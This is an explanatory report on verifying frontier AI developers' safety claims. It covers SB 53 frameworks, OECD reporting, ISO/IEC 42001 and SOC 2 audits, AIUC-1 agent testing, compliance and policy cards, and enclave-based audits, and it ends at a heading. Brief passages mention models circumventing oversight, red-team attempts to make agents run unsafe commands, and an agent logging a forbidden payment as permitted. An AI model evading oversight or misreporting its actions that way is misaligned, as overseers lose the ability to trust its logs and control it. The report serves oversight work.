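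Neither Anthropic's commitments page nor OpenAI's governance framework contains a statement that the company followed its framework throughout a stated period. Anthropic came closest in October 2024, when it reviewed the first year of its scaling policy and reported four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. Outsiders couldn't confirm that judgment, but they learned what had gone wrong and what the company changed afterwards.

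### Which framework binds?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and named it as its framework for that act and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains its voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

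Both companies say their own idea of good practice may go beyond the law, and Anthropic adds that it may also differ from it. Differing definitions are one reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework. For example, SB 53's coverage depends on how much computing a model's training used, but OpenAI's voluntary policy doesn't. Legal risk is probably another reason, though neither company gives it in its announcement. SB 53 makes the legal framework enforceable, so a cautious lawyer would prefer to keep ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

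OpenAI's two documents fit this explanation. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that, under the voluntary policy, a model with a "Critical" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent rule. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of three risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. But OpenAI doesn't attach particular safeguards to a tier. It decides whether to continue by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it publishes no figure for an acceptable risk. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation,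 such as using a model to interfere in an election, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

Anthropic's two documents cover different dangers. According to the company's summary, its voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The legal framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation when it announced the legal framework in December 2025. It may have added the subject later or left it out of the announcement.

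Readers can tell which document binds a company by finding where the company names its framework under a particular law. In California, the binding document is OpenAI's governance framework, and OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for it. In the EU, where OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible, the same text is only a public summary of OpenAI's safety framework. The AI Office receives the full version and will hold OpenAI to it, but the public can't read it. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will probably test each developer against the framework it names under the law, so their reports might not mention a broken promise in a voluntary policy.

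SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about voluntary policies, so Anthropic would risk violating it by claiming to follow its scaling policy while knowingly ignoring it. But the act's duty to publish and justify a material change covers only the legal framework. The boundary is less clear for OpenAI, whose legal framework refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary one for details of how the company governs deployment. A court might treat that appendix as part of the binding text, but none has yet considered the question.

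### A line-by-line reading

A small sample of twelve entries each from Anthropic and OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much an outsider can check. Anthropic's entries are the nine items under "Internal and External Risk Assessments" and the first three under "Public Report on AI Systems" in the 23 July 2026 version of its commitments page. OpenAI's are the sentences in sections 4, 5 and 7.2 of its May 2026 governance framework, except those that only give examples, and the last sentence of section 7.1.

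An entry is "linked" if its claim is specific enough to test and it points to public documents or a site where a reader can look. It is "unlinked" if the claim is specific enough to test but the entry points to no public evidence, and "general" if almost any conduct would satisfy the claim. Where an entry makes several claims, the grade applies to the one shown.

| Entry | Claim, in short | Grade | Reason |
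|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1 | Evaluates models at "defined intervals" | General | Gives no interval |
| Anthropic 2 | Develops threat models with outside experts | General | Names no expert or threat model |
| Anthropic 3 | Uses internal and external testers to look for deception, jailbreaks and misuse | Unlinked | Names the subjects but cites no results |
| Anthropic 4 | Takes account of experts' feedback | General | Any consultation would do |
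| Anthropic 5 | Has worked with the UK and US government testing bodies and METR | Unlinked | They could confirm it, but the entry cites no report |
| Anthropic 6 | Publishes some of its research on emerging risks | Linked | Names two blogs |
| Anthropic 7 | Tests policy topics with outside experts | General | Names no topic or expert |
| Anthropic 8 | Carries out "thorough testing" before release | General | Doesn't define "thorough" |
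| Anthropic 9 | Has achieved the ISO/IEC 42001 standard | Unlinked | Names no certifier or date |
| Anthropic 10 | Publishes a system card with each new model family | Linked | Readers can match cards to releases |
| Anthropic 11 | Publishes risk reports every three to six months | Linked | Readers can compare the reports' dates |
| Anthropic 12 | Publishes both of its safety frameworks | Linked | Readers can open them |
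| OpenAI 1 | Documents its risk assessments in a model report | Unlinked | Doesn't indicate where to read one |
| OpenAI 2 | Publishes details in system cards or elsewhere at launch | Linked | Readers can match cards to launches |
| OpenAI 3 | Updates a model report if its basis is "materially undermined" | General | OpenAI judges when that is so and what update is appropriate |
| OpenAI 4 | Decides every six months whether to update reports on its most capable models | Unlinked | No promise to publish the decision |
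| OpenAI 5 | Skips the update in three cases, such as when a stronger model is due within a month | Unlinked | Depends partly on private plans |
| OpenAI 6 | May run lighter evaluations "from time to time" | General | Running none would satisfy it |
| OpenAI 7 | May seek input from outside experts | General | Seeking none would satisfy it |
| OpenAI 8 | May rely on commissioned and public research | General | Using none would satisfy it |
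| OpenAI 9 | Publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Unlinked | The first version has no changes to show |
| OpenAI 10 | Assesses the framework at least every 12 months | Unlinked | No promise to publish the result |
| OpenAI 11 | Considers whether the framework is adequate | General | Gives no measure of adequacy |
| OpenAI 12 | Draws up and carries out a plan to correct any departure from the EU Code | Unlinked | No promise to publish the plan |

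Anthropic has four linked entries, three unlinked and five general, while OpenAI has one linked, six unlinked and five general. The difference in linked entries is weak evidence about the companies, because Anthropic's page mostly describes current practice and OpenAI's framework mostly sets rules for the future. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), its account of the EU codes it has endorsed, refers to more public evidence, including system cards and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Some grades are debatable. A regulator might consider OpenAI 3 specific enough to test, and a reader who finds a useful link behind the words of an unlinked entry could upgrade it.

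All five entries with links are claims that a company has published something. An outsider can confirm that Anthropic issues system cards and risk reports, but the sampled claims about how either company tests its models or makes decisions come without evidence.

Anthropic says it "may employ" the nine risk-assessment techniques it lists, so it doesn't strictly claim to have used all nine on any one model. OpenAI likewise says that it may consult outside experts. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's use of outside assessors, and OpenAI's statement arguably meets that requirement without committing the company to using any.

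An auditor would help most with the unlinked entries. With access to OpenAI's records, it could easily find out whether the six-monthly decisions and the yearly assessment took place. It could do little with the general entries, because OpenAI cannot fail them.

### The OECD's reports on the G7 code

Companies choose what to put on their own pages, which makes the pages hard to compare. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks companies a common set of questions about how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 countries adopted this voluntary code, which lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, in 2023. Companies have been able to report on it since February 2025.

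The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, explain. The sections dealt with:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and information security;
- transparency about AI systems;
- governance and incidents;
- labelling of AI-generated content;
- safety research;
- benefits to society.

Some questions were specific, such as how often a company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, but respondents could write as much or as little as they liked. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. The researchers concluded that this freedom attracted a wide range of organisations but made their answers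 hard to compare.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on 15 April 2025, but their reports were very different. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than refer readers to the company's own pages, mostly the Transparency Hub. The hub lists the G7 code among its related commitments, so a reader who follows the references ends up back at Anthropic's own description of its practices.

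These references also go out of date. Anthropic answered the question about insider threats by pointing to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By July 2026 it had renamed the section "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and the section had no entry on insider threats, so a reader would need an archived copy to see what the answer referred to.

OpenAI wrote out most of its answers. For instance, it reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined GPT-4o before launch, and it gave the URL of the system card. This counts as a linked claim by the standard of the exercise above, and it concerns testing, not just publication.

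The OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and focus on the questions relevant to that role (OECD, 2026). OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* uses tick-boxes for many answers, which should make reports easier to compare, though a tick gives a reader less to check than OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-4o.

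By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list contained 35 reports from that year. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, it appears, Google. The other nine had not, including SoftBank and Amazon, although both had pledged in May to use the new version. Meta and xAI were absent from both rounds.

Publication dates don't reliably show whether the others renewed on time. The OECD published 31 of the 35 reports on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months after the first reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. It dates Anthropic's second report to the second quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's and OpenAI's to the third, so at least Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have taken more than a year to renew. The OECD had encouraged organisations to use the new version by 1 September, which may explain much of the delay.

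The OECD's documents differ on whether organisations must update their reports annually. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a report at least every 12 months and allows late organisations to be removed from a public list of participants. The launch notice only invites organisations to update their reports annually. The pilot also requires organisations to attest that their answers are accurate and true to the best of their knowledge. This is the closest thing to an annual attestation by developers themselves in the documents discussed here, but developers do not attest that they conform to the code, and the OECD doesn't certify that they do.

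The OECD does not check the substance of the reports. Under the pilot's rules, staff verify that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. In a newer notice beside the list of reports, the OECD says it does not review their content before publication. It can still remove an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. Because it does no checks of its own, however, it would probably have to learn of the problem from a journalist, a regulator or someone inside the company.

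## What do certificates and assurance reports cover?

An outside audit supports Anthropic's claim to have achieved ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The auditor examined how Anthropic organises its work on AI, and the certificate doesn't include any model's safety test results. Other certificates and assurance reports cover data security or the behaviour of a particular AI product, and the public can read only some of them.

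### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records through which a company runs part of its work. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that a company seeking certification of its AI management system first works out how the standard applies to it, including whether it provides, produces or only uses the AI systems concerned. The company then writes a scope statement listing the products, sites and activities the management system covers. The company chooses this scope, so a developer could certify only the team behind one product.

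Next, the company assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. An annex to the standard lists 38, such as assessing how an AI system could affect people and testing it before release. In a "Statement of Applicability", the company lists the controls it has adopted, which can include its own, and justifies leaving out any of the 38. Auditors may therefore have checked quite different controls at two certified developers.

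The audit has two stages. The auditor first reviews the system's documents and design, then checks whether the system works in practice, typically by interviewing staff and sampling records. The company must correct any major failure before the certifier issues a certificate. The certificate lasts three years if the company passes a surveillance audit each year. These yearly audits are usually narrower than the original. To renew, the company needs a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

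A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells automation software, shows what a customer receives. A-LIGN, the certifier, issued it on 21 October 2025, and it expires on 21 October 2028. It applies to the management system "as defined by the scope" and cites version 1.2 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 4 June 2025. A customer would need that version to see which controls A-LIGN checked, because Automation Anywhere may have changed its list since.

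National bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, can accredit certifiers. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had become the first certifier to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three such bodies. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. Its topics include auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest, how long audits should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025).

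ISO and IEC published that standard only in July 2025, after certifiers had audited Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic for their first certificates. Later surveillance audits have probably followed it.

### What developers' certificates cover

AWS announced its certificate for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe in November 2024. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to the AWS security blog. Customers can use models from several developers through Bedrock. The certificate concerns how AWS manages that service, so a customer can't infer from it that another company trained its model carefully.

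Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January 2025, so on the usual cycle it must renew around early 2028. A help article on Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, lists the certificate among the company's credentials and refers users of its consumer products to another article. Users of the free chatbot would therefore need to read the scope statement to know whether the certificate covers it. They may not have to ask Anthropic for a copy, because the company has posted its certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards for cloud computing. Sierra and Zendesk, which sell AI for customer service, have also posted their certificates there.

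### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Business customers also often ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on how a company protects the systems and data it handles for others. It uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which always include security. The company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant tests these claims and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

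In a Type I report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose a developer requires managers to review access to its model weights every quarter. For a Type I report, the accountant would check that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type II report covering a year, the accountant would look for records of the four reviews and list any that managers missed. The accountant may still give a favourable opinion if a review was missed, so customers should read the list of exceptions too.

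Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with current and prospective customers who agree to keep them confidential. The reports describe security controls in enough detail to help an attacker, and the accountants write them for readers who know the system well enough to interpret the results. A SOC 3 report, the public version, contains the accountant's opinion, the company's assertion and a short description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and their results. In the example above, the public could learn that the developer received a favourable opinion but not that it had missed a review.

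Anthropic holds Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products and asks customers to request copies. Such a report can be useful evidence that a developer protects its customers' data and, if they are in scope, its model weights. It normally doesn't cover whether a model gives dangerous answers.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing compliance reports, of producing fake ones. The Tech (2026), MIT's newspaper, describes the writer as a former Delve client. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and it joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to the newspaper.

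The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver, alleged that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the observation periods had ended and marked controls as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) noted that, if the claims were accurate, hundreds of companies might be relying on attestations that didn't reflect real controls or tests. DeepDelver also alleged in *Delve* that the company hosted public trust pages listing security measures nobody had implemented.

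Delve denied the claims, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what DeepDelver called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. By early April, Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways. Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which summarised a TechCrunch article. Co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. That isn't an admission that it fabricated reports, and the central allegations remained unproven at that point.

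Even by Delve's own account, a customer needs to know which audit firm signed a report and what work it did. With the full SOC 2 report, the customer can look up the firm and check that it signed the opinion after the period covered by the report had ended. A badge on a trust page allows neither check. But even a careful reader of the full report might not notice if a company's software had invented the evidence.

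### The STAR for AI registry

The Cloud Security Alliance has a registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). Its AI programme, STAR for AI, has two main levels, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. Both use the AI Controls Matrix, a common list of security and governance controls, and a questionnaire on how a company implements each one.

| Level and route | What the company provides | Who checks it |
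|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Completed questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | Completed questionnaire | Automated scoring system |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | Scored questionnaire and an information-security certificate extended to AI | Certification body |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | Scored questionnaire and an AI management certificate extended with further controls | Certification body |
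| Level 2, SOC 2 | Scored questionnaire and a SOC 2 report extended to AI | Accounting firm |

Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2025). The first version used ISO/IEC 42001, so Microsoft holds a certificate too. An auditor had examined each company's management system, but the company itself had answered the questions specific to AI security in a questionnaire. The alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that also covers the additional AI controls.

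Anyone can look up a company in the registry, which makes it more useful to outsiders than a report available only on request. But a listing could reflect weeks of auditing at the company or a form the company filled in, so a reader has to check the level as well as the date. The alliance's overview of STAR for AI doesn't give the number of listings or a deadline for renewing a self-assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry is still subject to yearly surveillance audits and renewal after three years.

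Developers also help develop the criteria. Anthropic reports that it collaborates with the alliance on controls for the AI industry. Its engineers know which controls are practical, but a developer also benefits from criteria it can easily meet.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AI agents can take actions, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answer questions. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company attached the July 2026 release to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board. That release contains 51 active requirements, some of them optional. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

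Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires repeated tests of the AI agent itself. At least every three months, outside testers try to make the agent produce harmful or false answers, or use its tools in ways it shouldn't. An auditor reviews the company's controls every year. AIUC accredits the auditors, carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate.

Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has earned AIUC-1 certification. According to Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, the audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's controls, and evaluators ran several thousand scenarios over two rounds of testing to try to get the agent to write insecure code, run unsafe commands and delete data. The tests covered Cursor's desktop and cloud agents in a "representative enterprise configuration", so a customer who has switched off some of the safeguards can't rely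 on the result. Moras gives no failure rate in the public announcement but refers readers to the full report in Cursor's trust portal.

This is much closer to evidence about safety than a management certificate is, but AIUC has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, tests the products, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. He also notes that the customer chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent".

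AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This argument is reasonable for common losses such as mistaken refunds, but weaker for rare disasters, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit and may exclude some kinds of harm. AIUC's incentive to look for the worst outcomes could therefore be much smaller than the public's interest in preventing them.

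Since July 2026, companies in the STAR registry that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to show it on their listing (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Cloud Security Alliance staff are among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, so the alliance, which hosts the registry, is not wholly independent of it.

### If a certified developer's model helps with a cyberattack

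Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital learns that the model's developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the certificate's scope includes the model, the hospital can infer that the developer had a system for assessing and managing AI risks, and that an auditor found it working in the records they sampled. The hospital can't infer how good the model was at hacking or how often it refused to help.

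The standard sets no maximum score on a hacking test. The developer might have tested the model, found that it could help with attacks, judged the remaining risk acceptable and recorded its reasons. All of this could conform to the standard. The auditor may also never have looked at this model, since a developer can release several between yearly audits.

If the developer had skipped a test that its own procedures required, the hospital would have better grounds for complaint. ISO/IEC 42006 has sections on complaints, special audits and the suspension of certificates, so a certifier could investigate and take the certificate away. But the hospital would first need to learn about the skipped test, which the certificate wouldn't show.

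An AIUC-1 certificate for an agent built on the model would address the question more directly, though less directly than its quarterly tests might suggest. The requirement on preventing misuse for cyberattacks mainly calls for the results of the model developer's own tests of hacking ability and safeguards. Detecting and blocking malicious requests is only one of the controls that a company "may" adopt. The requirement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also relies on the developer's results. A third-party certificate can therefore depend largely on the developer's own evidence about these two dangers. Outside testers would examine cyberattacks directly if the company had listed them among its own high-risk outputs.

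AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model can't establish whether a particular agent is under control, because that also depends on the agent's tools, permissions and instructions. A model that scores poorly on hacking tests could still do damage if a company gave it an administrator's password. AIUC recommends reassessing an agent whenever its tools, permissions or instructions change.

Defenders of management certificates can fairly reply that an auditor can check a developer's processes, whereas nobody can certify that a model will never help a criminal. A test result applies to one version of a model under particular conditions and may be out of date within months. An auditor can, however, establish whether the developer ran the tests it had planned, whether somebody with the authority to delay a release read the results, and whether staff fixed the problems. A developer that does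 these things reliably is more likely to notice when its next model is dangerous. Anthropic makes a similar case by describing its certification as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks.

This is a good reason to value the certificate, but a developer can follow a reliable process and still apply a lax threshold. The hospital would also need the threshold and the model's results. The developer may have published both in its safety framework and system card, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't evidence that the figures in either are accurate. An auditor could provide some of this assurance without judging how much risk is acceptable, by checking that the published scores match the developer's internal records and that the tests used the version of the model that customers received.

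## Can software produce and check a compliance card?

Software can fill in much of a compliance card, a short structured record of the facts relevant to whether a model, dataset or AI system follows a given set of rules. It can also compare the card with those rules almost instantly, but it usually can't check whether the entries are true. Since 2025, researchers have used secure computer chips to verify one kind of entry, the result of a particular test on a particular model.

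### How Compliance Cards work

An AI product often combines a model from one company with datasets from others, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the parts as well as the whole. The company selling the product may not know how a supplier collected its data. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Aleksandrov and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each supplier record the relevant facts on a card that a program can read. The program then combines the cards and predicts whether the whole project complies with the Act.

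Each project has one project card, a data card for every dataset and a model card for every model.

| Card | Who should fill it in | Examples of what it records |
|---|---|---|
| Project card | The product's developer | Intended purpose, presence on the EU market, risk category, risk management, human oversight |
| Data card | The dataset's creator | Data governance, how representative and complete the data are, checks for poisoning |
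| Model card | The model's creator | Tests for the intended purpose, accuracy, robustness |

("Model card" is also the older name for the mostly prose documents that developers publish with their models.) Each entry pairs an attribute with a value, preferably a yes-or-no answer or a whole number. Software can process this format easily, but it leaves suppliers little room to explain a doubtful case.

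The algorithm works through the cards as follows:

1. Read the entries that determine which rules apply, such as the product's purpose.
2. Stop if the card system doesn't cover the project, or if the Act doesn't apply to it or exempts it.
3. Return "not compliant" if the project involves a practice that the Act prohibits.
4. Establish whether the project is a general-purpose model or an AI system.
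5. For a general-purpose model, check all the cards against the rules for such models, including the extra rules if it poses systemic risk.
6. For an AI system, check all the cards against the high-risk rules if it is high-risk. Also check the project card against the rules for every AI system and any special transparency rules that apply.
7. Return "compliant" only if the project passes every check.

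### A project with one bad dataset

Suppose a company in the EU market sells a tool that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The tool uses one model and two datasets of past applications, A and B. Dataset B contains hardly any applicants over 50, and its supplier records on the data card that the dataset isn't representative. Every other entry meets the rules.

| What happens | Is B's entry "representative"? | Is the tool marked high-risk? | Verdict |
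|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fills in the cards correctly | No | Yes | Not compliant |
| The company replaces B with a better dataset | Yes, for the new dataset | Yes | Compliant |
| B's supplier ticks the wrong box | Yes, falsely | Yes | Compliant |
| The company misclassifies its tool | No | No, falsely | Compliant |

In the first case, the algorithm finds the failed entry at step 6 and rejects the whole project, no matter how good the model and dataset A are. The company can then try another dataset and run the check again. Having a lawyer review every combination would be slow and expensive.

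When the supplier ticks the wrong box, the algorithm receives the same answers as it would for a good dataset and gives the same verdict. The company could then sell a tool that breaks the Act, and it would be responsible for the tool even though the supplier made the mistake.

The company's own mistake in the last row does more damage. The algorithm doesn't check the data cards for a system that isn't high-risk, so one wrong answer about the product causes it to skip every check on the data. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the entries that determine which rules apply.

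Even a careful supplier could struggle with the question about dataset B. The data might represent apprenticeship applicants well but senior management applicants badly, and the supplier can't anticipate every buyer's purpose. All three cards record an intended purpose, so a buyer can look for a mismatch, but somebody still has to judge whether the data suit the buyer's purpose.

Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues released their *Compliance Cards* algorithm as open-source code. They describe its output as a prediction and had not yet compared its accuracy, speed or cost with those of a manual review. The project page links to the code and an application on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but lists no company that uses the system.

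Other tools have similar limits. An earlier Hugging Face checker, described in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, only tested whether a model card contained certain headings. The *EU AI Act Compliance Kit* (2026) classifies a system and checks it against individual articles of the Act, but it relies on a description the user supplies. The evidence that people can complete such records for real projects is somewhat better. *TechOps* (2025) includes documentation for a dataset of skin tones and a model that picks out human silhouettes in photographs.

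### System cards from the release pipeline

Cards that people write by hand can become outdated, as the date on Anthropic's model report seems to have. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes generating system cards from the release pipeline, the automated steps a company uses to build, test and ship its software.

Each stage of the pipeline would supply facts it already has, such as the model's version, its test results and the settings of its safety filters. A script would merge them into a card, and a validator would check the card against a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may contain. The pipeline would then sign the card, give it the same version number as the release and publish it in formats for people and for software. People would still write some entries.

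The company could also use the card to control releases. For example, the pipeline could block a new version if the card lists a known hazard but doesn't record what the company has done about it.

In the group's invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard an identification number, strengthens its filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card with a summary of the fix. A customer could see what went wrong and which parts of the system changed. However, the card's version history skips from 1.0 to 1.2, and its link to the incident report works only inside the company. A schema that only required a history and a link would accept the card despite both flaws.

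Automation should prevent copying mistakes and stale version numbers, but the developer still controls the pipeline and decides which facts reach the public card. The Red Hat group explicitly allows for a fuller internal version of the card. It has published proof-of-concept code and sample data, and in 2025 it described industry adoption as future work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, but the group found that most cards were PDFs or web pages without a structure that software could check.

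### Policy Cards for agents

A system card describes what a company built, but an AI agent also needs limits on what it may do in a particular job. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing these limits as rules that software can enforce. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to refer it to a person.

Mavračić's example for a British bank includes these rules for an agent that makes payments:

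- allow a payment of up to £2,000 to a familiar payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7 and a few other conditions hold;
- refer the payment to a person if the risk score is 0.7 or more, or if it sends at least £1,000 to a new payee;
- deny the payment if the identity check failed or the payee is under sanctions.

A low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee fits none of these rules. The full card may contain another rule for it, but Mavračić's validator doesn't test whether the rules together cover every case. It checks things like the format of each rule, the order of dates and whether required entries are present.

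The company validates the card before deployment and records its version. While the agent works, software checks each proposed action against the rules and logs the decision. Auditors can later replay the log to see whether the agent followed its card. An attestation can therefore use the card as its criteria and the log as its evidence.

Auditors would still need to read the targets carefully. The bank's target is a violation rate of 1 per cent over 30 days, so an agent that attempted 100,000 payments in that period could break its rules 1,000 times and still meet the target. Certain breaches, such as paying a sanctioned party, would trigger an immediate review.

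Mavračić allows either the agent or a separate gateway to enforce the rules. A gateway is probably safer, because an agent that misread its card could make a forbidden payment and log it as permitted.

The evidence for Policy Cards so far comes from examples in banking, medical triage and military planning. Mavračić reports that the cards passed the validator but doesn't report any live deployment, and lists adoption by institutions as future work.

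### What a digital signature proves

Suppose dataset B's supplier signs its data card. The signing software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the card's contents, and uses the supplier's secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes a "no" on the card to "yes", the hash changes and the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that the card came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. If the supplier ticked the wrong box before signing, the signature would still be valid.

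The buyer still benefits, because the supplier can't easily deny having made the false statement. But a pipeline can sign a card without anyone reading it. A supplier's declaration, as ISO/IEC describes it, needs a named signatory, and a signature from a company's server doesn't show which officer, if any, is responsible for the claim.

A signature is stronger evidence when the signer ran the test. Marino and colleagues mention a Hugging Face feature that evaluates models on Hugging Face's servers and signs the scores. But the developer of a valuable unreleased model may be unwilling to let another organisation hold a copy.

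### Attestable audits

Secure hardware could let an auditor test a model without getting a copy of it. The hardware runs the test in an enclave, an environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The chip can also sign a report identifying the software inside. Engineers also call this report an "attestation", but no person is accountable for it, so "hardware report" is a clearer name.

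Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software, and its chip signs a hardware report.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report, then send the model and the test to the enclave in encrypted form.
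4. The enclave computes hashes of the model, code and questions, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second report that ties the result to those hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run it if it doesn't.

The second hardware report shows that this test produced this score on this model, if the hardware and software worked as intended. An ordinary signed card would show only that the developer claimed the score. The last step lets customers confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested.

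That step requires developers to serve their models from enclaves, which some cloud services can already do. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

### The Gemini pilot

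In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. With MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, and AVERI, an institute for AI verification, they ran part of a private safety benchmark inside an enclave. They ran a second private test with Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content in a Singaporean context. They believe this was the first time enclaves had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark from each other. A smaller trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

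The auditors wanted to protect their questions because a developer that sees them might train on them, even by accident, and raise the model's score without making it safer. Google wanted to protect the model's weights and the code that runs it. Either side could also hide parts of its code, but the enclave would restrict the hidden parts to approved operations that can't send data out.

A hardware report identifies software only by its hash, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what software the hash came from. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get exactly the same file. If that file's hash matches the one in the report, the reader knows what the enclave was running. Users can't check the chip's lowest-level software this way because its source is closed, so they must trust the manufacturer.

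### How much the hardware costs

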